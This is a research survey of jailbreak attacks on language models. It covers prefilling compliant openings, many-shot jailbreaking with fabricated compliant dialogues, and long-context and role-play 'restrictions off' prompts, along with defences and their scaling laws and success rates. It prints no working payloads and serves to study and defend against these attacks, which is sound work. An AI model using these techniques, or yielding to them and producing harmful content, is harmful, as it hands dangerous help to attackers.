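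Even if this training had stopped prefilling completely, that would not have ruled out a conflict between refusing and continuing the text. A model that learns to refuse after harmful text must also become less likely to continue that text. The new data cover cases that earlier training missed, but they may work by strengthening the model's tendency to refuse until it outweighs the tendency to continue.

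### How long the protection lasts

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested Qi and colleagues' method with much longer openings. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, then used the beginnings of those answers as prefills. With 500 prefilled tokens, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four benchmarks. A version trained on recovery examples refused between 47% and 61%, still well below its refusal rate with short openings.

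The protection was also easy to undo. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. After 50 steps, its refusal rate under 100-token prefills fell from 90% to 10%. Nothing in that data taught it to continue harmful answers. More practice at following instructions may have made the model favour continuing over refusing again, which would be evidence of a conflict between the two. Or the model may simply have forgotten a new skill that it had learned from few examples.

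Qi and colleagues had found that their retrained model stayed safer than the original after fine-tuning on harmless data, though fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning on harmless data leaves direct refusals mostly intact but quickly erases the model's ability to refuse once it has started a harmful answer.

### Reducing prefilling without interrupted answers

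Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, made prefilling less effective without adding any refusals that start mid-answer. They began with versions of three open-weight models whose built-in refusals had been stripped out, and trained them on pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to the same request. They used direct preference optimisation, which has the following loss for each pair:

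loss = −log σ(β × m)

m = log [P(safe) / P_ref(safe)] − log [P(unsafe) / P_ref(unsafe)]

P_ref comes from a fixed reference copy of the model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The margin m measures how much more the model prefers the safe answer than the reference does. As m grows, that pair's effect on the model shrinks in proportion to 1 − σ(βm), so training moves the model away from the reference less and less.

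Their method introduces pairs gradually from easy to hard. A pair is easy if the untrained model's own answer already resembles the safe one. The method also divides training into three stages and makes the current model the new reference at the start of each. This resets m to zero, which returns the push to half its maximum. The table shows how often prefilling succeeded after each kind of training.

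| Training on the same pairs | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (random order, fixed reference) | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Gradual difficulty, fixed reference | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Three stages, updated reference | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| Both changes | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Together, the changes cut the average success rate from 45% to 23%. The training data are the same in every row, so wider coverage can't explain the difference. Updating the reference lets the model move farther from where it started, which is one of the fixes that follow from the conflict explanation. But gradual difficulty worked about as well with the reference fixed, so moving farther from the starting model explains only part of the improvement. The unsafe answers in the pairs also contained plenty of text from well past their openings, and the model may just have learned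 more from it under the new schedule.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer, as the drop in the log of its probability. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after staged training. With natural logarithms, a drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely. So standard training greatly changed the model's predictions late in the answer, yet prefilling still worked on 34% to 60% of requests. This fits Young's warning that a model can differ from its base model there without being ready to refuse.

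They report that the gains on direct harmful requests were largest for kinds of harm that the training data rarely covered. This is true in percentage points, since the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% for the rare kinds and from 16.5% to 4.4% for the common ones. But both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the method doesn't seem to help proportionally more with the rare kinds.

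### Reopening the assistant's turn

Special tokens in a chat model's input mark whose turn it is. In ordinary safety training, the tokens that open the assistant's turn come immediately before every refusal. Zhang and colleagues tried inserting those opening tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer.

At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation so far, adds the opening tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the model starts to refuse, the software ends the answer there. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues. This method doesn't change the model's weights.

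Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused fewer than 25% of requests after a 100-token prefill. With the opening tokens added, it refused more than 95%, even after 500 tokens. After a 500-token prefill, Gemma 2 9B refused almost no requests without either method, 47% to 61% with recovery training, and 79% to 94% with the opening tokens added. Adding the tokens therefore led Gemma to refuse more often than training it specifically for this situation did, even though the tokens taught it nothing new.

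Zhang and colleagues then looked for the signal behind these refusals. They trained a linear classifier to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, using about 600,000 recordings of the model's internal activity at the inserted tokens. It was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations across several families of models. The same kind of classifier did much worse on activity at the last token the model had written. On Gemma 2 9B, the inserted-token classifier flagged at least 99.7% of the 500-token prefills on every benchmark and wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of the questions in any harmless benchmark.

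These results suggest that the model has information that the text is harmful, but that nothing in the middle of an answer leads it to act on that information. One small model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, often failed to refuse when the opening tokens appeared again, yet the classifier still caught nearly every harmful answer using the model's internal activity.

The classifier alone would be weak evidence, because a signal can be readable without the model using it to decide whether to refuse. Harmful instructions hundreds of tokens long are easy to recognise, and two separate safety classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested caught between 91% and 99.6% of them. A base model with no safety training might carry the same signal, because predicting text well requires keeping track of its subject.

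The restored refusals are stronger evidence because they are the model's own behaviour. But the opening tokens put the model in the position where it learned to refuse, and they also end the passage it was continuing, so a refusal no longer has to reverse the previous sentence. The first change should help if the coverage explanation is right, and the second should help if the conflict explanation is right. The harmful request is also still in the conversation, so the model may be refusing it again without judging the answer.

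A line break also separates what follows from what came before, but it gave the classifier a much weaker signal than any of the tokens that open a turn, which suggests that training position plays a role. However, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only for the classifier, not for refusals.

If lack of coverage is part of the cause, then the models already have most of the information they need to tell which requests are harmful. Safety training taught them to act on that information at one point in the conversation, and prefilling moves them past it. This would also explain how 256 examples could make such a difference to Llama 2, since the examples only had to teach it to refuse in more places, not what harm is.

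### Deciding before answering

The defence in *ShallowDefend* takes the opposite approach and relies more on the start of the answer. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards it for making the right decision in the last turn of a long conversation.

The method works well against attacks spread over several messages, which it was designed for. The average share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. But the model also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, which consists of safe questions that sound dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4%.

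Prefilling is a harder case for this defence. When the researchers overwrote the model's decision, its replies could become safer or less safe, so an attacker who controls the start of the output can target the decision. Training made the replies somewhat more resistant to this, but the approach makes most sense on a service where users can't write any of the model's output.

### Open-weight models in 2026

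Anyone can run an open-weight model without the extra software that Zhang and colleagues' defence needs, so protection has to come from the weights. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested 50 such models on 179 clearly harmful requests with 23 kinds of forced opening, preparing five versions of each kind for every request. A kind of opening counted as successful on a request if at least one version led to an answer that two judge models both rated as substantial help with the harm.

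On most of the large recent models, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. An attacker who could try every kind would have succeeded on nearly all requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family of reasoning models they were less safe. Recovery training had been public since 2024, but whatever developers had done by early 2026 had not reliably stopped prefilling.

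These rates allow for repeated attempts, which can produce harmful answers even without prefilling. Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no forced opening, and DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The most resistant models rarely gave harmful answers even with repeated attempts, so nearly all of the attack's success on them comes from the forced opening.

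#### Agreement is not enough

Prefilled openings that only agreed to help succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across six recent models. Openings that agreed and also named the task succeeded on 47.1%, and more elaborate openings succeeded even more often. If safety training affected only the first few tokens, all openings that got past those tokens should work about equally well.

After a general promise to help, the model can still continue with something harmless, such as safety advice. Once the opening names the harmful task, a harmless continuation is no longer natural. This fits the idea that the model's tendency to continue depends on how far the opening already commits it to an answer. Training could also contribute, because general agreement has been the standard opening in published attacks for years and developers may have trained against it.

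Openings that scrambled the text, for example by reversing it or breaking it up with punctuation, were among the least successful. Such text is surely rare in safety data, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't make a prefill work. The opening must also be easy for the model to continue. Scrambling may also have made the answers less useful, although the researchers cleaned up the outputs before judging them.

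#### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer. In their main test of these models, Struppek and colleagues placed the forced text at the start of the reasoning. Several models then wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these responses as successful attacks because the harmful content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

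The late refusals are similar to what Zhang and colleagues saw when they reopened the assistant's turn. The model continues the harmful text until the point where a final answer begins, then refuses. It can evidently still refuse even after pages of harmful text.

Some reasoning models resisted prefilling better. The 23 kinds of opening together succeeded on 75% of requests for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, compared with nearly 100% for most other models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B usually rejected the request when the forced text was in its reasoning, and the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests. But attacks tailored to each model raised success to more than 80% on Qwen3-Next and more than 90% on GPT-OSS, so the resistance was partly specific to the original attacks.

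Even if training stopped prefilling completely, people could still get open-weight models to answer harmful requests by editing the weights to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of three models that other people had edited this way. These versions answered between 78% and 98% of the harmful requests without prefilling.

### Closing the interface

A company that keeps its weights private can stop users from writing the start of the model's answer, but Anthropic offered prefilling as a feature for years. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for skipping introductions, producing fixed formats such as JSON, and keeping Claude in character during role-play.

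Anthropic removed prefilling with Claude 4.6, whose Sonnet version it launched in February 2026. Its migration guide says that a request with a prefilled answer now returns an error, and suggests using structured outputs or system prompt instructions instead. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, confirms in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that the restriction covers Claude 4.6 and later models, including on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

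Anthropic has since restricted other ways of controlling the model's side of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn off that model's reasoning. The service also checks whether anyone has changed the earlier conversation since the model produced a piece of reasoning. For newer accounts, sending that reasoning back after such a change causes an error by default.

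Blocking prefilling in the interface doesn't change the model's probabilities P(y | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ). It only stops users of the service from choosing ŷ₁ to ŷₖ. If the weights leaked, prefilling would work as well as it did before, unless Anthropic had also changed the training. Outsiders can no longer easily check whether it has, because they would test this by prefilling answers, which the service now blocks. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 came from a model that still accepted prefilled answers, and it is little evidence of how later Claude models would behave.

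An attacker can also try to reach a similar state without prefilling. Prefix injection gets the model to write a compliant opening itself, and repeated sampling may produce one by chance. The attacker still controls the prompt and can fill it with made-up exchanges in which an assistant has already complied.

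## Why do hundreds of examples of compliance weaken refusal?

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker invents a long series of earlier, compliant answers but doesn't write any part of the model's actual answer. The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. People normally use this ability harmlessly, for example by showing a model a few translations before asking for another.

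Researchers had already tried the attack with a handful of examples, but it became more powerful as models could take in more text at once. The largest context window, which is the limit on that text, grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the extra room for hundreds of examples and found that the attack's effectiveness follows a simple curve called a power law.

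### From five examples to 256

Anil and colleagues generated the examples with a model that follows instructions but has had no safety training. They shuffled the questions and answers, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the real request and sent everything to the target model as a single message. The basic version of the attack needs API access, because apps such as ChatGPT don't let users insert a fake conversation history.

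Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The attack failed with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to four kinds of request, as judged by a classifier that was about 98% accurate on hand-labelled answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
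|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which contained nearly 70,000 tokens. Milder misbehaviour required fewer examples. After about eight examples of an assistant insulting people, Claude 2.0 answered innocent questions with insults more than half the time. With enough examples, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all almost always gave the unwanted answer to yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes.

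A separate group within the team repeated the attack with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. The most successful other attack in HarmBench's published results for that model succeeded on 2%.

### The power law

Success rates reveal little while they are stuck near zero, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers:

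NLL = −log P(harmful answer | n examples, request)

A lower NLL means a likelier answer. With natural logarithms, a probability of 2% gives an NLL of about 4, a probability of 37% gives 1, and certainty gives 0. The average NLL fell as the number of examples n grew, following the law

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how quickly more examples lower it, and K is its lower bound. When K is zero, a plot of log NLL against log n is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α.

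The next table uses invented numbers to show the probability that a model complies with one request, with K = 0 throughout. The last two columns show the effect of doubling C and of halving α.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed to reach any given probability, so a 37% chance of compliance takes 256 examples instead of 64. Halving α instead raises the number from 64 to 4,096. If α fell to zero, the NLL would stay at 8 and the model would comply about once in 3,000 attempts, however long the prompt. Raising K would also limit compliance at any prompt length. With K = 3, for instance, the probability could never exceed 5%.

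For yes-or-no questions, the NLL measures the chance of the unwanted answer directly. For longer answers, it measures the chance of one exact text, so it runs into the hundreds. The examples usually came from the same source as that text, so part of the fall in NLL must come from the model learning their style rather than becoming more willing to help. The counts of harmful answers in the first table don't have this problem, and they also rise steadily.

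#### The same curve on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also found power laws on six ordinary benchmarks, including tests of trivia, logic and common sense. They used the base model behind Claude 2.0 and measured the negative log-likelihood of the target answers. They take the results as some evidence that the attack works through the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. If so, a defence that blocked the attack might also stop models from learning useful things from their prompts.

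A shared curve is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many processes produce power laws. Anil and colleagues show how easily one arises in a toy model that doesn't refer to safety or harm. In the model, a single attention head averages the information from n examples. As n grows, the average approaches its long-run value, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

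Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks and so needed fewer examples. This is worrying because a general improvement in ability can make the attack work better. In an older family of models, however, results on a truthfulness benchmark and a set of maths problems fitted a law in which size changed the height of the curve but not the exponent.

### What safety training changed

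Anil and colleagues tracked how the curve changed during ordinary instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, so the model became less likely to misbehave when the prompt held few examples or none. But the exponent didn't fall and K didn't change significantly, so each doubling in the number of examples still cut the NLL by the same proportion as before.

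They then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples. The examples and the final request were harmful in some prompts and innocent in others, but the target answer was always harmless. In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept had risen again, but the exponent had barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, had the same result.

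After the supervised training, examples of bad behaviour still made bad answers more likely, by as much as before, although examples of good behaviour no longer had the corresponding effect, presumably because the model already gave good answers by default.

This is why the 2024 study was pessimistic about training as a defence. How much pessimism is justified depends on α, because doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α). In the invented example, that is a factor of four. If α were 0.1, the factor would be 1,024, and an attack that had needed 64 examples would need about 65,000, or more than 20 million tokens at the average length of the examples used on Claude 2.0.

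Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may be enough for a model with a limited context window, but they worry that attackers could lower the intercept again by adding another jailbreak. Their tests after targeted training used long written answers, so some of the remaining slope may reflect the model learning the examples' style.

### Signs of both causes

The examples of compliance fairly clearly create a conflict between in-context learning, which pushes the model to continue the pattern, and safety training, which pushes it to break the pattern. Safety training also likely has a gap in coverage, because ordinary safety data probably include few conversations in which the assistant has already complied dozens of times. Several of the experiments give evidence about how much the conflict and the gap each contribute.

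#### Unfamiliar formats

Anil and colleagues changed the labels that mark whose turn it is in the fake dialogue by swapping the user's and assistant's labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". On the test that elicits insults, these changes left the slope about the same but appeared to make the attack more effective. They suggest that the new formats were outside the safety training data. Since the content of the examples hadn't changed, the result is evidence for a gap in what that training covered.

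They also found the direction in a model's internal activity that separates the user's label from the assistant's, then replaced both labels with unrelated words, such as the names of fruit. Within a few exchanges, the activity at each new label had shifted towards the role that label stood for, so the model had learned the format from the prompt.

However, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that made-up labels weakened the attack on Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect that this small model had trouble following the new labels. If so, an unfamiliar format helps the attacker only when the model can still understand it, just as Base64 worked on GPT-4 but not on its smaller predecessor.

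#### Varied examples

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually can't supply examples that already contain it. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on other topics would also work. When the request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from all categories except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. For requests in most other categories, using examples on different topics reduced the success rate, but the rate still rose with the number of examples.

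The failure of the narrow examples is evidence that gaps in safety training data don't fully explain the attack. A prompt with a hundred discriminatory answers is surely as rare in that data as one with a hundred harmful answers on mixed topics, so if unfamiliarity were enough, both should have worked. The varied prompt differs in that it suggests an assistant that will answer anything.

#### Adding a second jailbreak

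Anil and colleagues combined the many-shot attack with a competing-objectives prompt by attaching the same agreeable opening to every exchange, including the last one. This made harmful answers more likely at every length tested, so the examples alone evidently hadn't produced the full effect that a conflict can have. But an opening attached to the final exchange works much like prefilling, which seems to exploit both a conflict and a gap in coverage, so this result can't separate the two causes.

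Combining the examples with another jailbreak doesn't always make the attack stronger. A string found by GCG, the automated search, greatly raised the chance of a harmful answer when there were no examples, but had much less effect in longer prompts. Anil and colleagues think the string worked only at a certain position in the text. When they ran the search on a prompt that already contained ten examples, the resulting string worked about equally well at different prompt lengths.

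### Evidence about who is speaking

One theory of in-context learning treats it as a form of Bayesian inference. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, so predicting the next word well depends on identifying which kind produced the text so far. Suppose there are only two possibilities, an assistant that refuses harmful requests and one that complies. By Bayes' theorem, after n examples,

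odds that the assistant complies = prior odds × (P₊ / P₋)ⁿ

P₊ is the probability that a complying assistant would give an example's answer, and P₋ is the same probability for a refusing assistant. If the prior odds of a complying assistant are 1 to 10,000 and P₊ is twice P₋ for every example, the probability of a complying assistant is about 1% after seven examples, 62% after 14 and 99% after 20. If safety training cut the prior odds a hundredfold, the attacker would need only about seven more examples to reach the same probability.

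*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve from this idea, with an added constant for how much a model learns from each example. The curve was fitted to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and personality questions. The chat version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples its fitted probability of being in the unsafe mode still levelled off near its maximum. On this reading, safety training makes the unsafe assistant seem unlikely at first but leaves the model able to imitate it.

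They also trained small models from scratch on artificial data with a known prior. Fine-tuning on one type of sequence mostly shifted the prior towards it, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. Direct preference optimisation also changed what the models had learned about each type. So whether training only shifts the prior may depend on the method and amount of training.

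The Bayesian curve's fit alone can't establish that models are Bayesian, because other curves fit about as well. Across seven chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.163, and three alternatives, including the power law, had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Most of the differences between the curves were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proven the theory.

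#### Changing the prior directly

A stronger test is to change the prior while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the number of examples needed changes as predicted. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity as it runs. They computed the direction from the difference in activity between two contrasting sets of prompts. Their formula for the odds of an unwanted persona after N examples is

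log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−δ)

Here b is the model's starting inclination and m is the strength of the steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples, and δ makes each example count for less than the one before.

Llama 3.1 8B needed fewer examples to adopt a persona when it was steered towards that persona, and more when it was steered away. The formula's predictions of the switching point had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual values. The personas included psychopathy and narcissism, and the tests used yes-or-no questions. This is good evidence that the effects of an initial inclination and accumulated examples add together, at least for short answers. It is less clear that the same formula would describe whether a model writes detailed instructions for a crime.

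The formula also helps explain why the attack can seem to start working suddenly. The log odds may rise smoothly while the probability stays close to zero, and then a few more examples raise the probability above one half.

#### Newer models

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, September 2026) applied a similar two-mode theory to models that read both text and images. With twelve text examples, the attack's success rate rose from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini 3.5. The attack also deliberately distorted the text or images, and stronger distortions made it more successful, so these figures don't show how well plain examples would work on these models.

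More varied examples worked better here too. Eight text examples succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 26% of attempts when they all covered one topic, and in 42% when each covered a different topic.

Their theory predicts that each benign example should count as evidence against compliance. The results on GPT-5.4 support this only in part. Two harmful examples and six benign ones gave a success rate of 12%, about the same as no examples. But four of each gave 29%, the same as four harmful examples alone, so the benign ones apparently made no difference. A fixed amount of evidence per example is hard to reconcile with both results.

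### Reading examples as a kind of training

Another explanation is that harmful examples in the prompt affect a model much as fine-tuning on them would, but only for one conversation. Earlier theoretical work had found that a transformer's calculations on its prompt can resemble steps of gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training. In May 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to jailbreaks in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*.

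Researchers recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the last token of a harmful request, varying the number of examples of compliance before it. They plotted this activity on two axes that separate ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones. With one example, the request was among the harmful prompts. As they added more, it moved steadily toward the harmless prompts, and with 16 it was among them. Prompt length could account for some of this drift, because long prompts may weaken refusal even without harmful examples.

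To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues approximate the change in activity Z for a request x as

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η / N) × Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

Lᵢ is the model's prediction error on the i-th harmful answer, and η is the size of the training step that the prompt imitates. In this formula, the activity moves in the direction that training on those answers would push it. But the formula averages over the N examples, so sixteen similar examples would move the activity no farther than one would, unless η also grew with N. The formula therefore offers a reason for the direction of the drift but doesn't explain why the attack gets stronger with more examples.

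The training account is compatible with the Bayesian one, and the drift fits both. If a model has in effect inferred that it is continuing a complying assistant's words, its activity must represent this somewhere, and steps resembling gradient descent could produce that representation.

It fits less well with a simple conflict explanation, in which the model represents the request as harmful but complies anyway. If the model's activity has come to resemble its activity on a harmless request, the usual trigger for refusal may be missing. But two axes capture only a small part of that activity, and the rest could still contain information about the harm.

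### Training that does flatten the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried training against the attack, with a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and others contained long runs of harmful or insulting answers followed by a proper reply. Half of the attack conversations used the model's real role markers, and half used made-up labels.

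The experiments included made-up labels because a company that runs a model can strip the real role markers from whatever users send, so attackers have to invent their own. The table shows the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate when the attack was about as long as the context window allowed, with up to 48 examples.

| Test | Original model | Original model, made-up labels | Retrained model | Retrained model, made-up labels |
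|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

The slope of the NLL also changed, going from −0.013 to 0.001 for insults, so extra examples no longer made an insult more likely. The retrained model was still as good at learning a simple labelling task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This suggests that a model can resist the attack without giving up in-context learning. However, the judges tended to prefer the style of the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations.

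Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up labels for the difference from the 2024 result. They report that without these labels, the retrained model didn't generalise beyond its training data. Prompt length may also matter. Their training prompts contained between 8 and 65 examples, so none of their tests went beyond the lengths the model had trained on, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on up to 30. Either explanation would support the view that the earlier training left a gap, because both concern what the training data covered.

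In another experiment, they also trained the model to predict some of the fake assistant's bad answers, expecting this to sharpen its distinction between the fake assistant and the real one. The training flattened the slope very effectively. This result fits the Bayesian account, in which examples matter only as evidence about the assistant now speaking. They judged the method too dangerous to pursue because it might teach the model to misbehave.

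The model's context window held only 8,192 tokens, so these experiments don't show what would happen with hundreds of examples. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope after retraining was still −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the attack would begin to work on that set at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. That is four times the model's limit, but much less than many newer models accept.

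### One refusal at the end

Defences can also change the prompt instead of the model's weights. Anil and colleagues tried two of these on Claude 2.0 in 2024. Putting 20 examples of refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful examples reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Putting a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues were therefore pessimistic mostly about training, although they left open how much the warnings would interfere with normal use.

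Chen and colleagues got a similar result with a single example. Their defence adds one harmful question and a refusal to every prompt, and its effect depends almost entirely on where in the prompt this pair is placed. The table shows the attack's success rate on HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Position of the added refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
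| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the real request | 4.2% |

The paper attributes the 63.5% to 32 harmful examples in one place and to 64 in another, so the baseline is a little uncertain. This doesn't matter for the comparison between positions, because with the refusal at the end, the attack's success rate stayed at or below about 4% even with 256 harmful examples.

Chen and colleagues explain this as a corrective training step that pulls the model's representation of the request back to where it triggers refusal. That can't be literally true of a refusal placed after the request, because in models of this type later tokens can't change how the model has already processed earlier ones. The refusal instead changes the activity at the point where the answer begins.

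The Bayesian account in its simplest form doesn't explain the result either. On that account, one refusal should barely count against dozens of compliant answers, and its position shouldn't matter. A more likely explanation is that the most recent text has the most influence on what comes next, so refusing again is a natural continuation right after a refusal. Similarly, Qi and colleagues made base models safer by starting their answers with a refusal, though here the refusal answers a different question.

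The defence hardly affected harmless requests, so it does more than make the model repeat itself. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. The model evidently still takes the original question into account. Its safety training was enough for it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and one well-placed refusal was enough to make it act on that distinction again.

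Larger models in the same study resisted plain many-shot prompts better. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on about 10% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 12% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 with 256 examples. Attacks that led up to the harmful request over several turns were much more effective. One succeeded on 46% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o and 57% to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

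Companies can also have a separate model screen prompts before the main model answers, but in-context learning can disrupt that model too. *LongGuard* (2026) tested such safety classifiers on 320 many-shot prompts. One of them, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, gave verdicts the software couldn't read in 88.1% of cases, because its output followed the format of the examples in the prompt.

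## Do long contexts weaken refusal even without harmful examples?

Adding examples to a many-shot prompt also makes it longer, and ordinary safety data probably contain few inputs as long as the largest of these prompts. The attack could therefore succeed more often with more examples because of the examples of compliance, the length, or both. If length alone weakens refusal, poor coverage of long inputs is a separate cause. If only examples of compliance weaken it, the model's tendency to continue the pattern becomes a stronger explanation.

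In Anil and colleagues' experiments, a long run of examples on one unrelated topic could still fail to jailbreak the model, which is evidence against length alone being enough. Later experiments suggest that length alone does little to weaken refusal in most recent models when the harmful request is stated plainly. Length matters more when the model has to infer that a request is harmful, and perhaps when the prompt also contains another jailbreak.

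### Replacing the examples with other text

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, concluded instead that context length is the main factor. They filled the prompts of six Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens, about the most these models accept, and then made one of 50 clearly harmful requests. The filler was harmful questions and answers on one or several topics, harmless questions and answers, essays, meaningless placeholder text, or a single exchange repeated many times.

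Their best evidence comes from varying the length of the examples. With 128 harmful examples, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B when each example had about 1,000 tokens, but on only 4% when each had about 250. When examples filled the whole context, the rates were 92% with the longer examples and 87% with the shorter ones. For this model, prompt length mattered more than the number of examples.

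The other results fit the conclusion less well. The table shows the attack's success rate with no filler and with about 128,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

| Model | No filler | Varied harmful examples | Varied harmless examples | One harmful example repeated | Essays | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 87% | 71% | 4% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 16% | 27% |
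| Qwen2.5 72B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 85% | 33% | 79% | 15% | 95% |

Only two of the six models became much easier to jailbreak with a full context, and Qwen2.5 14B became harder. On the two vulnerable models, the attack success rate depended heavily on what filled the context, even at the same length. When the examples all covered one topic, attacks on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 43% to 100% of requests, depending on the topic.

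The attack success rate also didn't rise steadily with length. With essays as filler, it reached 91% on Llama 3.1 70B at about 8,000 tokens, then fell to 15% at 128,000. A single harmless question and answer of about 250 tokens raised it from 3% to 83%, which length can hardly explain. With question-and-answer filler, the rate on the two vulnerable models rose sharply only in the last doubling of length, near the limit of their context windows. That rise could be a malfunction near the limit, in which case it would be weak evidence about long prompts in general.

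#### The jailbreak in the instruction

A bigger problem is that nearly all of these prompts began with a role-play instruction telling the model that its restrictions were switched off. That instruction alone raised the success rate on Qwen2.5 14B from 0% to 36%. Kim and colleagues report results with a neutral instruction only for varied harmful examples, where filling the context gave success rates of 92% on Qwen2.5 7B, 78% on Llama 3.1 70B and 22% or less on the others. The tests with harmless filler therefore show how extra text changes the effect of a jailbreak, but not whether a long harmless prompt weakens refusal of a plain request.

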